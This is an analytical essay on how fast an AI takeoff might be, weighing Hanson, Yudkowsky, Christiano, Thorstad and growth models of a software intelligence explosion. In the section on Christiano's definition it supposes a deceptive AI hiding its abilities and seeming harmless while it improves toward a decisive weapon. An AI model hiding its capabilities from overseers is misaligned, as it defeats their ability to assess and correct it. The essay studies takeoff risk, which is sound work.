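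He was less definite about when this would happen. Based on the number of doublings in the hunting and farming eras, the shift was already overdue in 2008, but based on the growth of brains, it should come by about 2075. If it were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth, and two years after that it might be a million times larger. In a later post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson expected the transition to last roughly a decade, with AI as its most likely cause and perhaps another transition a year or two afterwards. He thought this was plenty of time for ordinary testing of large computer systems to reveal problems.

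Hanson's history counts against a takeoff of days, but it doesn't rule out a takeoff of a few years. His forecast also requires more material resources than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky's AI could pull ahead in thinking alone, whereas an economy that doubles every month has to double its output of nearly everything people value, including buildings and machines.

The pattern also deserves only limited trust, because it rests on at most three speed-ups and the early population figures are rough. Hanson tested his models by fitting them to data up to 1900 and forecasting the next century, in which world output grew 37-fold. The simpler model came close, at 35-fold, but the one he preferred forecast only 22-fold. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had written a mathematical paper on the subject, thought the data were so bad that fancy mathematics might offer no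 more insight than verbal argument.

Others have found different patterns in much the same record. *Hyperbolic growth*, a post by Christiano, lists how long world output took to double each time since the year 0: 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. This looks more like continuous acceleration than a few separate modes. But the acceleration stopped around 1975, and each doubling since has taken 20 years or more. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that over 150 years of American history, engines, antibiotics, transistors and the internet transformed daily life, and many such inventions automated parts of research, yet none seems to have changed the long-run growth rate of the US economy. At the other extreme, a podcast interview that Grilo (2026) shared in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* makes a case for output doubling every year after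 human-level AI, even under heavy regulation.

### Trends and their causes

Hanson calls his method the outside view, a term from psychology. Experiments have found that people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they imagine this year's shopping in detail. Detailed plans make people overconfident. Hanson argues that anyone who imagines step by step how an AI might take off will similarly forget how quickly errors accumulate.

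Yudkowsky replies with the Lucas critique, published by the economist Robert Lucas in 1976. Economists had observed that lower unemployment went with higher inflation, which suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting some inflation. But the pattern came from a period when the US central bank was trying to keep inflation moderate. When the bank stopped trying, employers and workers came to expect inflation and changed their behaviour, and the old relationship shifted. Lucas concluded that a trend is a safe guide to the effects of a change only if the change does not affect the trend's causes.

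Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power every eighteen months or so, is Yudkowsky's main example. He once asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a graph that extended this trend past the point where a $1,000 computer matched a human brain, and on to the point where it was a billion times as powerful. Why would the trend stay the same once there were minds that powerful to design the chips? Kurzweil answered that machine superintelligence was what would keep Moore's Law going, and seemed to suggest that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as the designers got smarter. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two should match. (He adds that Kurzweil was answering on the spot and may have changed his mind since.)

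If eighteen months is how long human engineers need, then engineers who run on the computers they design should speed up along with them. After one doubling in 18 months, the next would take 9, the one after that 4.5, and the whole infinite series would be over in 36. The continuous version is short. Let x be the time that the engineers experience, in units chosen so that computing speed is eˣ. If they think at the speed of their computers, then

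dx/dt = eˣ

and the solution is a computing speed of 1/(c − t), where c is a constant. This goes to infinity when the calendar time t reaches c.

Yudkowsky takes this as a hint that research would go substantially faster, not as a forecast, since physical limits would intervene. It also shows how a takeoff can look slow for most of its duration, because the first two doublings take 27 of the 36 months and all the others fit into the last nine.

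To make an unchanged trend look absurd, he imagines engineers who think a million times faster than people and get through a year of thought in 31 seconds. They presumably wouldn't need eighteen months to produce the next generation of chips, but they would still have to wait for building and testing, and we can't work out how long that would take from Moore's Law or the Lucas critique. The critique is a good reason to expect the old trend to break, but it gives little idea of what the new one would be.

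The same dispute continues among economists. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* objects to a growth model calibrated on the past forty-odd years of data. One of the model's equations describes how existing ideas and research effort produce new ideas, and the post doubts that this process will stay the same once AI contributes to it.

### Which history to use

Yudkowsky also complains that everyone who takes the outside view compares AI with a different set of past events, or reference class. Kurzweil chose Moore's Law, and Hanson chose farming and industry. A participant in an online discussion chose "beliefs in coming of a new world", all of which had turned out to be false. There is no obvious way to settle the dispute. Yudkowsky accepts that the outside view works for Christmas shopping, since one Christmas is much like another, but he expects it to work badly when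 a new event differs more from past events than they differ from one another. He also thinks three or four transitions are too few to support a forecast as precise as Hanson's.

Hanson answers that every forecast relies on abstractions, but new ones are far too easy to invent, so we should test them on familiar cases first. He argues that when we reason about distant things, we have little choice but to use abstractions that have already worked, because "Far is just the wrong place to try new things." Thousands of economists have spent decades applying theories of growth to real economies, while Yudkowsky's "optimization power" had no such record.

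In the debate, Yudkowsky illustrated his approach with the death of Socrates. One could predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or one could predict it from the chemistry of hemlock and human nerves, without having seen anybody drink it. The second kind of reasoning can handle new things, provided they are made of familiar parts. This is a fair defence, but nobody had tested a theory of self-improving minds on even one such mind, whereas chemists had tested their theories on a great many substances.

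Yudkowsky also finds it hard to follow his own rule. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that in his later debate with Christiano, he compared AI to nuclear weapons, Bitcoin and the Wright brothers' aeroplane, while Christiano preferred computers, ships and chess programs. The first list suggests sudden change and the second gradual change, and each man had reasons for his choice. Hanson conceded in a comment on Yudkowsky's report that he had not left better-designed minds out of his model because he thought their effect negligible. This is a large concession because those minds are the most likely to break the trend.

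### A slightly worse version comes first

Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be emulations, software copies of scanned human brains. Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain scanning, which weakens this part of his case. Christiano's argument for gradual change does not depend on emulations. He reasons that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will be able to build a slightly worse one that is still very valuable. People will use it, so the most powerful system will arrive in a world that earlier systems have already changed.

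In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of a little under 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years requires average growth of 19 per cent a year.

Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff excludes a leap from normal life to superintelligence in a few weeks, but it allows a rise that most people would call sudden. Suppose output grew by 5 per cent one year, then by 10, 20 and 45 per cent in the next three. It would have doubled in four years, so his condition would hold even if output doubled again in the fifth. Only two or three of those years would look extraordinary while they were happening.

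*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Yudkowsky objects partly to using economic output as a measure. Governments may take years to allow self-driving cars on the road, but an AI does not need their approval to become dangerous. A deceptive AI might also hide its abilities. If its intelligence doubled every six months and it needed two more doublings to build a decisive weapon, its best plan would be to seem harmless for a year. In both cases, the economic figures would show little until very late.

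He also doubts that smooth progress on a graph means smooth progress in anything people care about. An AI whose IQ tripled every year would improve at the same rate going from 5 to 15 as from 66 to 200, but the first year would lead to a paper in a minor journal and the second would transform the world. Christiano replies that he is happy to make gradualist predictions about money, jobs or any other measure Yudkowsky considers important, and that Yudkowsky ought to name one.

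Christiano holds that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky's best reply is that "before" could mean five years or five days, and that the argument works only if it means years. A chain reaction with a k of 0.999 behaves very differently from one with a k of 1.001. He is right that continuity alone doesn't determine how long the transition takes. Christiano also needs the premise that developers will find and use the intermediate systems for long enough to matter. He argues that they will because heavy investment in a field leads people to make the smaller advances first. He thinks that the Go program AlphaGo was a sudden advance because few people had cared enough about computer Go to do this.

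The wide use of weaker systems since that debate fits Christiano's view, but Yudkowsky also expects steady progress until shortly before the end, and they struggled to find a prediction about the next few years on which they disagreed. World output has not come close to doubling in four years. If AI research speeds up inside data centres faster than factories and regulators can adapt, Christiano could be right about smooth progress in AI but wrong about the four-year doubling.

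### One project or many

In a local takeoff, a single project pulls away from everyone else, while in a global takeoff many projects, or the whole economy, advance together. Yudkowsky explains the difference by asking why the most advanced country doesn't keep pulling further ahead, and answers that knowledge crosses borders. When he wrote, China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by 3, because China could easily import what others had already discovered. Chimpanzees never caught up with humans because they could not import human genes.

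He expects a local takeoff if there are few leading projects, if they keep their discoveries secret, and if their systems are too different to use each other's improvements. A global takeoff is more likely if the systems are similar and an AI gains more by selling a discovery than by keeping it. Very high returns would favour a local takeoff regardless of these factors. If some trick produced superintelligence within five seconds, no rival would happen to find it in the same five seconds. Yudkowsky leaned towards a local takeoff for this reason, though the quick progress of chess programs after their developers began sharing code moved him somewhat towards Hanson's view.

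Hanson's favourite counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team used its own tools to improve its tools and was years ahead of everybody else, but it came nowhere near taking over the industry. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation is that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools fed back only weakly into the minds doing the inventing. The feedback from a mouse was weak, but it is much stronger from an AI that writes the code for its successor.

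Ben Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, tried to express the choice between secrecy and trade as an equation. An AI's intelligence depends on its software S, which it writes for itself, and its hardware H, which it buys with money it earns by working for others. If intelligence rises with

S^α H^β

where α and β measure how much each input matters, the AI does best to spend a share α/(α + β) of its effort on its own software and the rest on earning money. If the two matter equally, it spends half its time working for customers, even when hardware is getting cheaper. Its growth then depends on an outside economy that can pay for its work and supply the chips. A project could break away mainly through software that it kept secret. The model assumes that the AI can buy as much hardware as it can afford without driving up the price, which flatters the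 AI.

AI companies in 2026 partly fit both pictures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close competitors, and they sell access to their models to pay for computing power, as Hoffman's model would suggest. Customers and rivals can study what a model does as soon as it is on sale. Hanson listed many competitors and leaky information among the factors that keep a leader's advantage small. But the companies keep many of their training methods secret, and a firm may use a new model internally before anyone outside knows what it can do. On balance, this competition makes a runaway by one company less likely than it seemed in 2008, at least at the start of a takeoff.

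The race may not stay close, because the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability as growth speeds up. Suppose that one company is three months ahead of the next. If capability doubles every year, the leader is 19 per cent more capable. If it doubles every month, the leader is eight times as capable, and if it doubles every week, about 8,000 times. A race that is close now could therefore end with one winner, even if the second company stays only three months behind. Close competition doesn't slow a takeoff either, because each company has rivals who would gain from any pause, which gives it a reason to keep going even if it would prefer to stop and test what it has built.

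## Does each improvement make the next one harder to find?

Competition gives AI companies a reason to keep improving their systems, but each improvement may be harder to find than the last. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without throwing anything back. The first fish caught live in shallow water and are easy to fool. The rest are shrewder and swim deeper, so the time between catches grows from minutes to hours, days or weeks. He argues that nearly all research eventually gets harder in this way, and that AI research will too.

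He gives examples from several fields. In the 1950s, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

His main example is computer chips. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculates that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Their 2017 working paper estimates that the productivity of chip research fell by 6.8 per cent a year. It also reports that research productivity fell by about 5 per cent a year for seed yields, at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease, and at more than 85 per cent of the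 firms examined. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold.

Thorstad grants that AI systems doing research would escape part of the problem. Research gets harder partly because scientists have to learn more and more before they can add anything, and machines are good at holding large amounts of knowledge. But he thinks the main cause, fishing-out, would remain because it is "a feature of problems, not agents". Better researchers would just use up the easy discoveries sooner. Even a slow decline in productivity would become very large when compounded over many rounds of self-improvement.

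### Falling productivity and steady growth

Chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year for nearly half a century, even as the productivity of chip research fell. Both can be true because Bloom and colleagues define productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. If 18 times as many researchers produce the same percentage growth, productivity has fallen 18-fold, even though the same percentage now adds far more transistors. They say a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

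So the figures show that the industry had to keep adding researchers to keep progress from slowing. Thorstad answers that this can't go on, and he is right about human researchers, since no industry can multiply its staff and spending forever. If AI did the research, however, each improvement in AI would also enlarge the research workforce. The pace of progress would then depend on whether each improvement added enough workers to make up for the next one being harder to find.

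An improvement might not save enough money to fund the next one. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* describes a hypothetical company that spends $10 million a year making widgets. It pays $5 million for research that makes the process 3 per cent more efficient, which saves $300,000 a year. At that rate, the research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself, so the savings can't fund an accelerating series of improvements.

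### Duplication and fishing out

Economists usually describe this with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures duplication. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ is 0.5, because researchers get in each other's way or discover the same things. The exponent β measures fishing out. Each time A doubles, the percentage growth a given group of researchers can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β.

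With a fixed number of researchers and any β above zero, growth slows down. Ord shows how AI changes this. Let A be the efficiency of AI, meaning how much research it does per chip, and let C be the stock of chips that do research. If AI supplies all the labour, L equals C times A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Now suppose C is fixed. Each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which speeds up research by a factor of 2^λ, while fishing out slows growth by a factor of 2^β. Growth therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β. In terms of the ratio

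r = λ/β

the threshold is an r of 1. Ord works with the exponent 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at exactly the same point. If there is no duplication, r is also the same as p in the folded-in curve that Yudkowsky inferred from human evolution.

An acceleration of this kind, driven by better algorithms on a fixed stock of chips, is a software intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate it with an AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, then a little over 1 month, and the infinite series of doublings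 would take eight months in total.

Research gets harder in both cases. In the accelerating case, the tenth doubling takes 38 times as many papers as the first, but by then there are 512 times as many AIs to write them. Thorstad is right that rising difficulty compounds over many rounds, but the workforce compounds too, and we can't tell from his argument which grows faster.

### Ten doublings

Passing the threshold is not enough for a hard takeoff. Suppose AI efficiency has to double ten times, to about a thousand times its starting level. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, so the total time depends on the gap between λ and β and on how long the first doubling takes.

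| λ minus β | Ten doublings if the first takes 6 months | Ten doublings if the first takes 1 month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 20 months | about 3 months |
| 0.1 | about 45 months | about 7 months |
| 0 | 60 months | 10 months |
| −0.1 | about 84 months | about 14 months |

If the first doubling takes six months, none of these is a hard takeoff. When λ exceeds β by 0.1, growth accelerates and in theory reaches infinity, but the tenth doubling still takes more than three months. Even with a gap of 0.5, the takeoff lasts over a year and a half, although the tenth doubling takes only eight days. People would have a year and a half to notice the acceleration but very little time to respond near the end.

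The second column of results shows that the starting speed can matter more than the threshold. A process whose first doubling takes one month finishes in 14 months even though it gradually slows down, sooner than an explosion whose first doubling takes six months. Whether institutions will have time to respond therefore depends on both r and the speed of research just after AI takes it over.

Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of AI software now doubles about every six months. They guess that automation might cut this to a month or two, since the chips used to train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. How much these copies would speed up research depends on λ. If AI multiplied the research workforce by 100, research would go 100 times as fast if λ is 1, 10 times if it is 0.5, and about 2.5 times if it is 0.2.

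Duplication also affects how sharply growth accelerates, whereas r determines only whether it does. An r of 2 could come from a λ of 1 and a β of 0.5, or from a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.2. If the first doubling takes six months, the ten doublings take about 20 months in the first case and 35 in the second.

It is also unclear how much more intelligent an AI would be after ten doublings of efficiency, a roughly thousandfold gain. Thorstad cites a survey of computer chess and Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, the computing power used had grown exponentially, while performance had improved only linearly. If research ability follows the same pattern, AI might end up much less far ahead of people than a thousandfold gain in efficiency would imply.

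Ord points out that the equation describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, and not strictly one of intelligence. He regards it as something like a lower bound, because the AIs could also spend some of their effort on becoming cleverer, and presumably would when that was more useful. This is plausible, but it means the best-developed model of an intelligence explosion leaves out most of what makes the idea alarming.

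### Estimates from past research

Researchers can estimate r before AI does any research. When a technology and the effort spent on it both grow at steady rates, the boost from extra labour must balance the increasing difficulty of finding improvements. In that case, r is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort.

Chip density grew by 35 per cent a year and effective research effort by about 6.8 per cent, so r was about 5. Eth and Davidson report similar values from earlier work by Davidson: about 7 for computing hardware over its history, and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI between 2006 and 2022. They warn that both may be too high, because manufacturers also gained from practice and from larger factories. Still, r was probably far above 1 for chips, which are Thorstad's best example of ideas getting harder to find. A steep fall in research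 productivity is therefore compatible with acceleration, though this doesn't mean that chips could improve explosively, since new chips need new factories.

It also casts doubt on a sign proposed in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, which treats progress that depends on exponentially growing research budgets as evidence against a takeoff. Progress in chips depended on such budgets for decades. A better sign is how much progress each doubling of the budget produces.

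For AI software the values are lower and less certain. Eth and Davidson collected estimates from several fields, most of them made by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI:

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning to play games by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

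The image recognition estimate is the most relevant to modern AI. Between 2012 and 2022, the computing power needed to train a system to a given level of accuracy halved about every nine months. Epoch AI compared this with the number of people publishing research in the field, and got a range of 0.8 to 2.4 around its central value. Counting authors is a crude way to measure effort, because the average author may have been more or less able in 2022 than in 2012. The estimate also uses training efficiency, while the model requires a measure of how efficiently a finished AI runs.

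The estimate for algorithms in general is weaker still. It comes from dividing a typical improvement of 28 per cent a year by growth of about 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, but most programmers do not spend their time inventing algorithms. Eth and Davidson advise treating it with particular caution.

They then adjust their estimate of r upwards. Developers also improve models after the main training run, for example by fine-tuning them or giving them tools, which might double r. New abilities that do not show up as efficiency might double it again. Their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4. They conclude that better software alone could plausibly produce an explosion once AI does all of the research, but they call their case "far from a proof". Adjusting upwards is reasonable, but the size of the adjustments is mostly judgement, and without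 them the evidence from image recognition is consistent with an r above or below 1.

The practical effect depends heavily on where r falls in the range. If the first doubling takes a month and there is no duplication, an r of 3 means the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the first ten take less than three months in total. That would be a hard takeoff. With an r of 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and the first ten take more than four years. The first year could still be turbulent even as the doublings slow, because AI software would improve about thirtyfold in the first ten months, which Eth and Davidson think is roughly comparable to the present pace of progress in leading AI systems.

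### Better or cheaper

All these estimates measure AI progress with a single number. Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) that this makes quantity a perfect substitute for quality. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, which is how much work it does per chip on those tasks.

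An explosion needs both AI's efficiency and the range of tasks it can do to improve fast enough. If AI becomes ever more efficient but never learns to do certain tasks, human researchers have to do them, and their pace limits how much research can speed up. The limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for a lack of work on another. At the value Tadepalli uses, 0.61, an AI that could do half of all tasks at no cost would speed up research at most sixfold, and one that could do 90 per cent would speed it up at most about 370-fold. If tasks can't replace each other at all, the limits are twofold and tenfold.

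Suppose that AI learns to do more and more tasks but needs as much compute as before to run. The same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less compute. The number of AI researchers hasn't grown, and in this model a fixed number of researchers can't sustain exponential growth, let alone accelerate it.

This gives two versions of r, and each has to exceed 1. The efficiency version resembles the r of Eth and Davidson. To calculate it, Tadepalli pools four estimates and concludes that the computing power needed for a given task falls about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The ratio of the logarithms of these two rates gives an r of 1.07. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the estimate is far too uncertain to show whether r exceeds 1.

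The capability version is harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI completes in half of its attempts. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes a little under half of this growth to better software. He then uses the time people take on the 96 tasks in METR's test to infer that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. He estimates r at 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

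The calculation is weakest where it generalizes from test tasks to research. METR's tasks have a clear beginning, end and score, but much of the work in real research doesn't, such as deciding which question is worth a year's effort. If more of the remaining human work is of this kind, capability will grow more slowly than the calculation implies.

Tadepalli combined the uncertainties by running 200,000 simulations, each with inputs drawn at random from the ranges the evidence allows. An explosion occurred in 49 per cent of them. In 37 per cent, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. In 7 per cent, efficiency improved fast enough but capability did not, and in the remaining 7 per cent neither did. This result suggests that the historical evidence doesn't favour either side. He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges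 he chose and on data from a time when people did most of the research.

The simpler model above converts these estimates into takeoff times. If there is no duplication and the first doubling takes six months, an r of 1.07 gives ten doublings in about 49 months. The top of the interval gives 17 months, and the bottom gives roughly 1,800 years. If the first doubling takes one month, an r of 1.07 gives about eight months and the top of the interval about three. In this model, a hard takeoff therefore requires both an r above 1 and AI that speeds up research severalfold at the start.

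Tadepalli's model leaves out several things that could move the result in either direction. It includes only the chips that run AI researchers, so it can't show the effect of a shortage of chips for experiments. If AI becomes far better than any person at choosing what to investigate, the model treats this only as a gain in efficiency on that task. Humans also always do some of the work in the model, so it can't describe what happens once AI does all of the research.

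### The most useful measurement

The rate of efficiency progress is the most important unknown. Tadepalli calculates that learning its true value would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning the five other inputs together would remove only 24 per cent. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

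His four sources for this rate differ widely. The one that most closely measures the rate used in the model draws on the falling prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it finds that the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science fell about 3.2-fold a year. On its own, this would give an r of about 1.4. For another source, researchers retrained older kinds of AI model with and without particular innovations. They found that most of the efficiency gains between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help more as computing power grows. The gains that did not depend on scale were only 2.6-fold over the whole period, or about 9 per cent a year, which would give an r of about 0.1.

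If the first figure is right for a fixed stock of chips, a software intelligence explosion is more likely than not. If the second is right, an explosion cannot happen unless AI finds kinds of improvement that people have mostly missed. Neither figure is conclusive, because the price data cover a small group of models between April 2024 and November 2025, and the companies that sold them may have cut their profit margins as well as their costs. The retraining experiments relied on extrapolating from small models to very large ones.

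AI companies could do much better, because they know how much computing power their own models use. A company could choose a fixed set of research tasks and publish, every few months, how much computing power its best system needed to complete them. It would also have to publish how much human and AI labour went into the improvements, since r compares efficiency gains with effort. Tadepalli notes that the leading developers each report different statistics on how much AI has accelerated their research, and that it is unclear whether these are the statistics that matter.

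### Whether r would stay above 1

Even a precise measurement would describe only the present. Thorstad makes this objection to Chalmers, who defended the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Chalmers argued that the two differed relatively little in their ability to design things, but Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this example comes from a single moment at the beginning of computing, before people had used up the easy discoveries. An explosion requires high returns at every step, over a range nobody has experience with.

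World population shows how extrapolating accelerating growth can go wrong. It grew faster and faster for much of the twentieth century, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model fit the past data well, but extending its curve gave an infinite population in 2026. Its equation had the same general form as the one for AI with r above 1. In 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at about 11 billion by 2100.

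Eth and Davidson agree that r must eventually fall, and that it would be zero at the limit of what a fixed stock of chips can do. But they see no reason for that limit to lie just above human ability. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations on the way to adulthood, while developers of the largest AI systems in early 2025 used close to 10²⁶ for training. Training efficiency would have to rise nearly a hundredfold, or between six and seven doublings, just to match the brain. The comparison is rough, because nobody knows how to count a brain's operations exactly, but it suggests that researchers are not close to running out of improvements. An r of 3 could fall by more than half over those doublings and still be above 1, but an r of 1.07 would drop below 1 after only a small decline.

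## Can a long series of S-curves be climbed in a short time?

Once a line of research stops producing gains, progress continues only if researchers have another to pursue. Many technologies have advanced this way for decades, on one S-curve after another. An AI could climb such a series in months only if few curves separate human-level AI from vastly superhuman AI, or if faster research shortens nearly every stage of each climb.

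### How S-curves add up

The logistic equation for a single curve, dA/dt = gA(1 − A/M), has the solution

A(t) = M / (1 + e^(−g(t − m)))

where m is the date at which the technology reaches half of its ceiling M. The climb from 1 per cent of the ceiling to 99 per cent takes about 9.2/g. If the technology doubles every year to begin with, g is 0.69 and the climb takes about 13 years.

That is the pace of human researchers. If AI did the same work a hundred times as fast, g would be a hundred times as large, M would stay the same, and the climb would take 48 days.

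Kurzweil based his forecasts on the idea that a series of S-curves, taken together, looks like one smooth exponential. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he divided the history of computing into five paradigms: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each started slowly, improved rapidly and then levelled off, which put pressure on engineers to find the next. When vacuum tubes stopped getting faster, for example, transistors took over.

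The arithmetic works. Suppose each new technology has a ceiling ten times as high as the last, and reaches half of that ceiling ten years later. If we add the curves together, the total grows tenfold every decade, or 26 per cent a year, even though every technology in the series eventually stops improving. (Each curve's own early growth has to be faster than 26 per cent a year for this to work.) In general, if the ceilings rise by a factor of R every T years, then

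A(t + T) = R × A(t)

The long-run growth rate of the series depends only on R and T, not on the shape of the individual curves. If each new technology added the same amount as the last one, instead of R times as much, growth would be linear. If the gaps between technologies got longer, growth would be slower than exponential, and if they got shorter, it would be faster. So the fact that every technology levels off doesn't determine how fast the whole series grows.

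Progress stalls when one S-curve flattens and no new one is ready. The filament bulb barely improved for eighty years after engineers coiled the filament. People reached the Moon in 1969, and anyone extrapolating the trend in spaceflight would have expected large lunar bases by now. Computing has partly stalled too. Yudkowsky notes that the steady growth in single-processor speed broke down in 2004, although the number of transistors on a chip kept growing. Manufacturers responded by putting several processors on each chip, which helps only with work that can be split up.

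Theodore Modis, a critic of Kurzweil, thinks the logistic curve describes real growth better than the exponential does. He argues that by the time logistic growth seems about to explode, it can increase only about 100-fold more. Kurzweil calculated that the ultimate limit of computing lies trillions of times beyond what his forecast requires. That is a good reply about the limit, but a distant limit doesn't guarantee that somebody will find the next technology on time. Kurzweil's five paradigms don't guarantee it either, because they include only successions that worked.

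### The curves AI has climbed so far

For several years, developers improved language models mainly by using more data and computing power for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. More recently they have made large gains with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. They have also let models reason for much longer before answering. Eth and Davidson noted in early 2025 that the training after pretraining was becoming longer and more important for developing new abilities.

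Progress on these methods overlapped. Reinforcement learning works much better on a model that already knows a great deal from pretraining, and developers also used it to teach models to make good use of long reasoning. A later S-curve can therefore start before an earlier one has flattened, and the earlier curve can make the later one steeper.

Reinforcement learning seems to follow S-curves. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time to study how performance rises with training compute. It fitted S-curves to the results and could predict the performance of a 100,000-hour run from its early part. Some training methods had higher performance ceilings than others. Many of the details researchers argue about made training more efficient but barely changed the ceiling.

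This is good evidence that a given training method eventually stops producing gains. It is weaker evidence about AI as a whole, because researchers can replace the method, and because a test score can't go above 100 per cent. Ord compares accuracy with the time a model works between mistakes. A model whose accuracy rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent works ten times as long between mistakes, even though its accuracy curve looks almost flat. If accuracy reached 100 per cent, the time between mistakes would become infinite without anything strange having happened to the model. The 100 per cent limit doesn't explain a curve that flattens at 60 per cent, since the model is still failing many of the tasks.

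The choice of scale also affects Thorstad's evidence that chess programs improved only linearly while their computing power grew exponentially. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so the same programs improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord doubts there is any agreed fact about which scale is natural.

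It is harder to say how many curves are left. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. In the AXRP podcast episode *50* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland recalls how lead author Daniel Kokotajlo reasoned when the project began in 2024. To Kokotajlo, AI already seemed very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, so developers mainly had to train it to do those. On this view, one large curve remained before AI could do nearly all human work.

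Ord points to another possible gap. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on problems where a computer can check the answer, and performance may level off where it can't. For example, nobody can automatically grade a research strategy that takes three years to produce results. If AI needs a new method for such problems, a takeoff could stall until someone finds it, even if AI keeps improving at mathematics and programming.

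### Are the biggest gains already behind us?

An AI cleverer than people might not gain an advantage over us like the one we have over chimpanzees. Yudkowsky develops this objection at some length before rejecting it. Much of the human advantage comes from language and writing, which let knowledge build up over centuries and across a large population. Some of it comes from being able to grasp abstract ideas at all. A species learns to accumulate knowledge only once. If our ancestors have already made all the gains of this size, a larger or better-designed brain might bring only modest improvements.

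He answers that humans may have only just crossed these thresholds. We pass on knowledge slowly, through speech and years of schooling, while AIs might copy whole skills from one to another. But he concedes that the first small step could bring most of the benefit. A thousand minds that can share 1 per cent of their thinking might outdo a hundred million that share nothing, but it doesn't follow that a thousand minds that share everything would outdo a hundred million that share 1 per cent.

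Yudkowsky is less impressed by the idea that human intelligence is already fully general. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, a "General Intelligence Theorem" holds that any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable, so a superintelligence would have nothing to add. Yudkowsky points out that many people try to learn linear algebra and fail. With endless time and paper, such a person could simulate a great mathematician's brain by hand and still not understand linear algebra.

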